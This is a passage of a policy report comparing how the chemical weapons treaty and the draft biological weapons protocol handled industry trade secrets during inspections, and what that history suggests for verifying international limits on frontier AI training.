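The Office of Technology Assessment also considered instruments that would tell inspectors only whether a sample contained a controlled chemical. These would hide a company's other ingredients, but they could miss a new weapon not on the instrument's list. Software that searched training code for banned techniques and reported only "yes" or "no" would have the same weakness.

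Its overall conclusion was that inspections would add only marginally to the threat of industrial espionage, because bribing an employee would usually be easier than placing a spy on an international team. In a 1992 survey, eight of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to take their information, and the six incidents with a stated cost came to $86.25 million. The sample was tiny, and victims were probably more likely to reply, but the survey shows that companies were losing secrets before any inspector arrived. AI developers also lose secrets through departing staff, but this offers little reassurance if an agreement would give their files directly to a rival government.

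The nuclear inspectors' record also reassured the chemical industry. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no country or plant operator had ever complained that the IAEA had compromised its trade secrets. The manufacturers' association therefore saw "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW could keep secrets too. A new AI secretariat would have no record, and the IAEA's would be weaker evidence that the secretariat could protect secrets. Nuclear inspectors mostly count material and do not need to understand a company's best ideas.

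### Trade and a light burden

The treaty restricts exports of some chemicals to countries that do not join. In a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that the United States could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" by staying out. The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so a loss of $600 million would have been 1 per cent of its exports. The restrictions made ratification urgent in 1997, but they cannot explain why the association had supported a ban since 1978, six years before the United States proposed a treaty text.

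Complying would also take the companies little work. Webber told the senators that only about 200 American facilities would have to both report and accept inspections. The Commerce Department expected inspectors to visit about 40 commercial sites a year, so a facility might get a visit about once every five years. About 90 per cent of the roughly 2,000 companies with any obligation would only have to fill in a short form.

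Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, objected that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Webber answered that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million. The main small-business lobby, the National Federation of Independent Business, denied opposing the treaty, since it no longer expected the treaty to affect its members. Its position is not evidence of whether small firms trusted the OPCW with their secrets.

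### Stricter promises in the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. The protocol would require governments to declare facilities that could make biological weapons, including commercial ones. Inspectors would visit some of these facilities, either routinely or to clear up questions about a declaration, and would investigate suspected violations.

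*Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) compares the confidentiality provisions in the draft of early 2000 with the chemical rules, clause by clause. The draft included most of the chemical rules and tightened several.

| Subject | Chemical rules | Draft biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Staff secrecy agreements | Last until five years after employment | No time limit |
| Access by outside experts | OPCW notifies the state concerned | State concerned must consent |
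| Release with consent | State the information concerns must agree | State that supplied it must agree too |
| Records of who saw a file | Required | Required, and kept for ten years |
| Handling of data before members approve the secrecy rules | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Liability of the organisation for leaks | Excluded | Not excluded in these provisions; waiver of its immunity still under negotiation |

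Pearson and Sims, two British academics who supported the protocol, thought parts of the draft were too strict. They warned that a small organisation would depend on outside experts, so requiring consent each time could cripple an investigation. They also wanted to drop a rule barring staff from speaking publicly about the organisation's work without the Director-General's approval, because the rule would make the organisation look secretive.

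### What the drug companies objected to

American drug companies accepted much of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), members of the industry association PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists jointly supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits to plants that nobody suspected, which the scientists considered essential but the companies thought were not worth the risk to their secrets and reputations.

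The two groups also agreed on what American law should guarantee. Managers of a private site, not government officials, should decide what visitors could see. A company should help prepare any declaration about its facility and approve it before the government sent it abroad, and the law should provide a procedure for settling disagreements. Companies should be able to comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone who took part in a visit should sign a confidentiality agreement. The right to approve declarations would have given drug companies far more control than the chemical treaty gives chemical firms.

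The companies were cautious partly because they could lose so much with a single item. According to a 1999 American law quoted alongside the joint paper, "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment", and the potential loss was in the billions of dollars. A thief could grow more bacteria from a few stolen cells, just as someone who stole an AI checkpoint could copy it without limit.

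The companies also doubted that visits would catch anyone. Three drug, biotechnology and animal-health associations sent a letter to the White House, apparently in 1998, which Seachrist reported on in the trade publication BioWorld. They called a visit to clarify a declaration a "low-hurdle challenge inspection", which would bring a company bad publicity and might let a knowledgeable visitor learn its secrets. The industry considered scheduled visits useless because a violator could flush its equipment with bleach beforehand. An industry source added that companies would have a reason to declare as little as possible, since every detail might prompt a visit.

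The associations preferred detailed declarations and surprise inspections. A government that suspected a violation would present its evidence to a tribunal without warning the suspect, and inspectors would arrive within hours if the tribunal agreed. This would have spared most companies any inspection, but it depended on someone already having evidence.

Drug companies accepted some foreign inspections. British medicines officials already inspected some American plants that made sterile drugs for sale in Britain, and they needed a company's permission before releasing any information about it. The companies allowed these inspections because they wanted to sell in Britain, but the protocol offered them no comparable reward.

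The protocol's confidentiality provisions matched or exceeded the chemical ones, as its supporters said, but most of them governed what the organisation did with information it already had. The companies mainly wanted to stop visitors from obtaining confidential information, and to avoid visits they thought served no purpose.

Several governments held practice visits to show that the system could work, including a joint British and Brazilian visit in 1996. The governments generally reported that managers could protect their secrets while answering the visitors' questions. These results probably persuaded American companies less than trials at their own plants would have. Congress called for such trials in November 1999, only 20 months before the United States rejected the protocol. Monsanto's trial, by contrast, took place while negotiators could still change the chemical treaty.

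### How much business secrecy mattered in 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States would not support the protocol. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving anyone's ability to verify compliance. The administration also feared the protocol would weaken export controls and expose American research on defences against biological weapons.

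Business secrecy was one reason the Bush administration rejected the protocol, but probably not the decisive one. The final compromise text left access during routine visits largely to the visited country's discretion, so the United States could have shielded its companies. The companies had supported declarations and investigations, and a government concerned only with their secrets could have proposed a protocol limited to those. Instead, the administration rejected the whole approach and offered no amendments. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Inspectors' questions about such work would have embarrassed the government far more than they would have embarrassed a drug company.

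The companies' resistance still mattered because it made the protocol politically easy to reject. Senators who voted against the chemical treaty in 1997 had to disregard the country's largest exporting industry, but in 2001 no important industry was asking Washington to accept the protocol.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies most exposed | About 140 in the United States | Drug, vaccine and biotechnology firms | Perhaps a few dozen worldwide |
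| Useful life of a secret | Often many years | Often many years | Months to about two years |
| Most revealing item | Records of a production process | A living strain | Training code or a checkpoint |
| Main security concern | Military sites | Research on biological defences | The companies' own models |

In most respects AI is closer to the biological case. A single file or checkpoint can contain much of a company's advantage. Governments also have their own reasons to keep such files from rivals. In January 2025 the United States adopted export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, though it withdrew them that May. An American government might therefore refuse to send a checkpoint abroad even if the legal promises satisfied the developer.

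Export law could also obstruct inspections. In 1993 some foreign nationals could not inspect an American chemical plant until the US government issued an export licence, which could take six months. Congress had to make an exception for OPCW inspectors. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, since showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector can count as an export even inside the United States.

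Negotiators could consult every AI developer more easily because there are so few, but each developer would face far more scrutiny than a chemical company. Inspectors might come for every large training run rather than once in five years. A single developer's refusal to cooperate would also matter more, because no association could outvote it and still claim to represent the industry.

Training secrets lose value much faster than a bacterial strain does, so a leak might do less lasting harm. Fast change also makes neutral inspectors harder to find. Some experts wanted the OPCW to train its own staff instead of hiring from chemical companies, or to bar inspectors from working in private industry for at least five years after they leave. But an AI expert who had spent five years outside the industry would understand little of the code.

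AI developers also have more to lose from the agreement itself than chemical and drug companies did. Those companies did not sell the weapons that their treaties banned, but an agreement to limit frontier training would restrict AI developers' core business. Even a perfect guarantee of confidentiality would therefore remove only one of the developers' objections.

### What AI developers have asked for

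Some of the clearest statements by AI developers about sharing information abroad concern the EU. When Google signed the code of practice in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the AI Act. Google signed despite its concerns, much as American drug companies accepted British inspectors in return for access to the British market.

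The contracts developers made with private evaluators in 2026 are more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the right to redact what evaluators publish, similar to the drug companies' demand that site managers decide what visitors see.

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation to coordinate a slowdown. Like the chemical manufacturers in 1978, it endorsed a goal before governments had agreed on terms, which gave it a chance to influence those terms. The chemical industry then had 14 years to negotiate the details and test them in its own plants. AI developers could start similar trials before any treaty exists. They could let an outside engineer inspect a training run under the proposed rules, then ask what the engineer could rebuild from memory.
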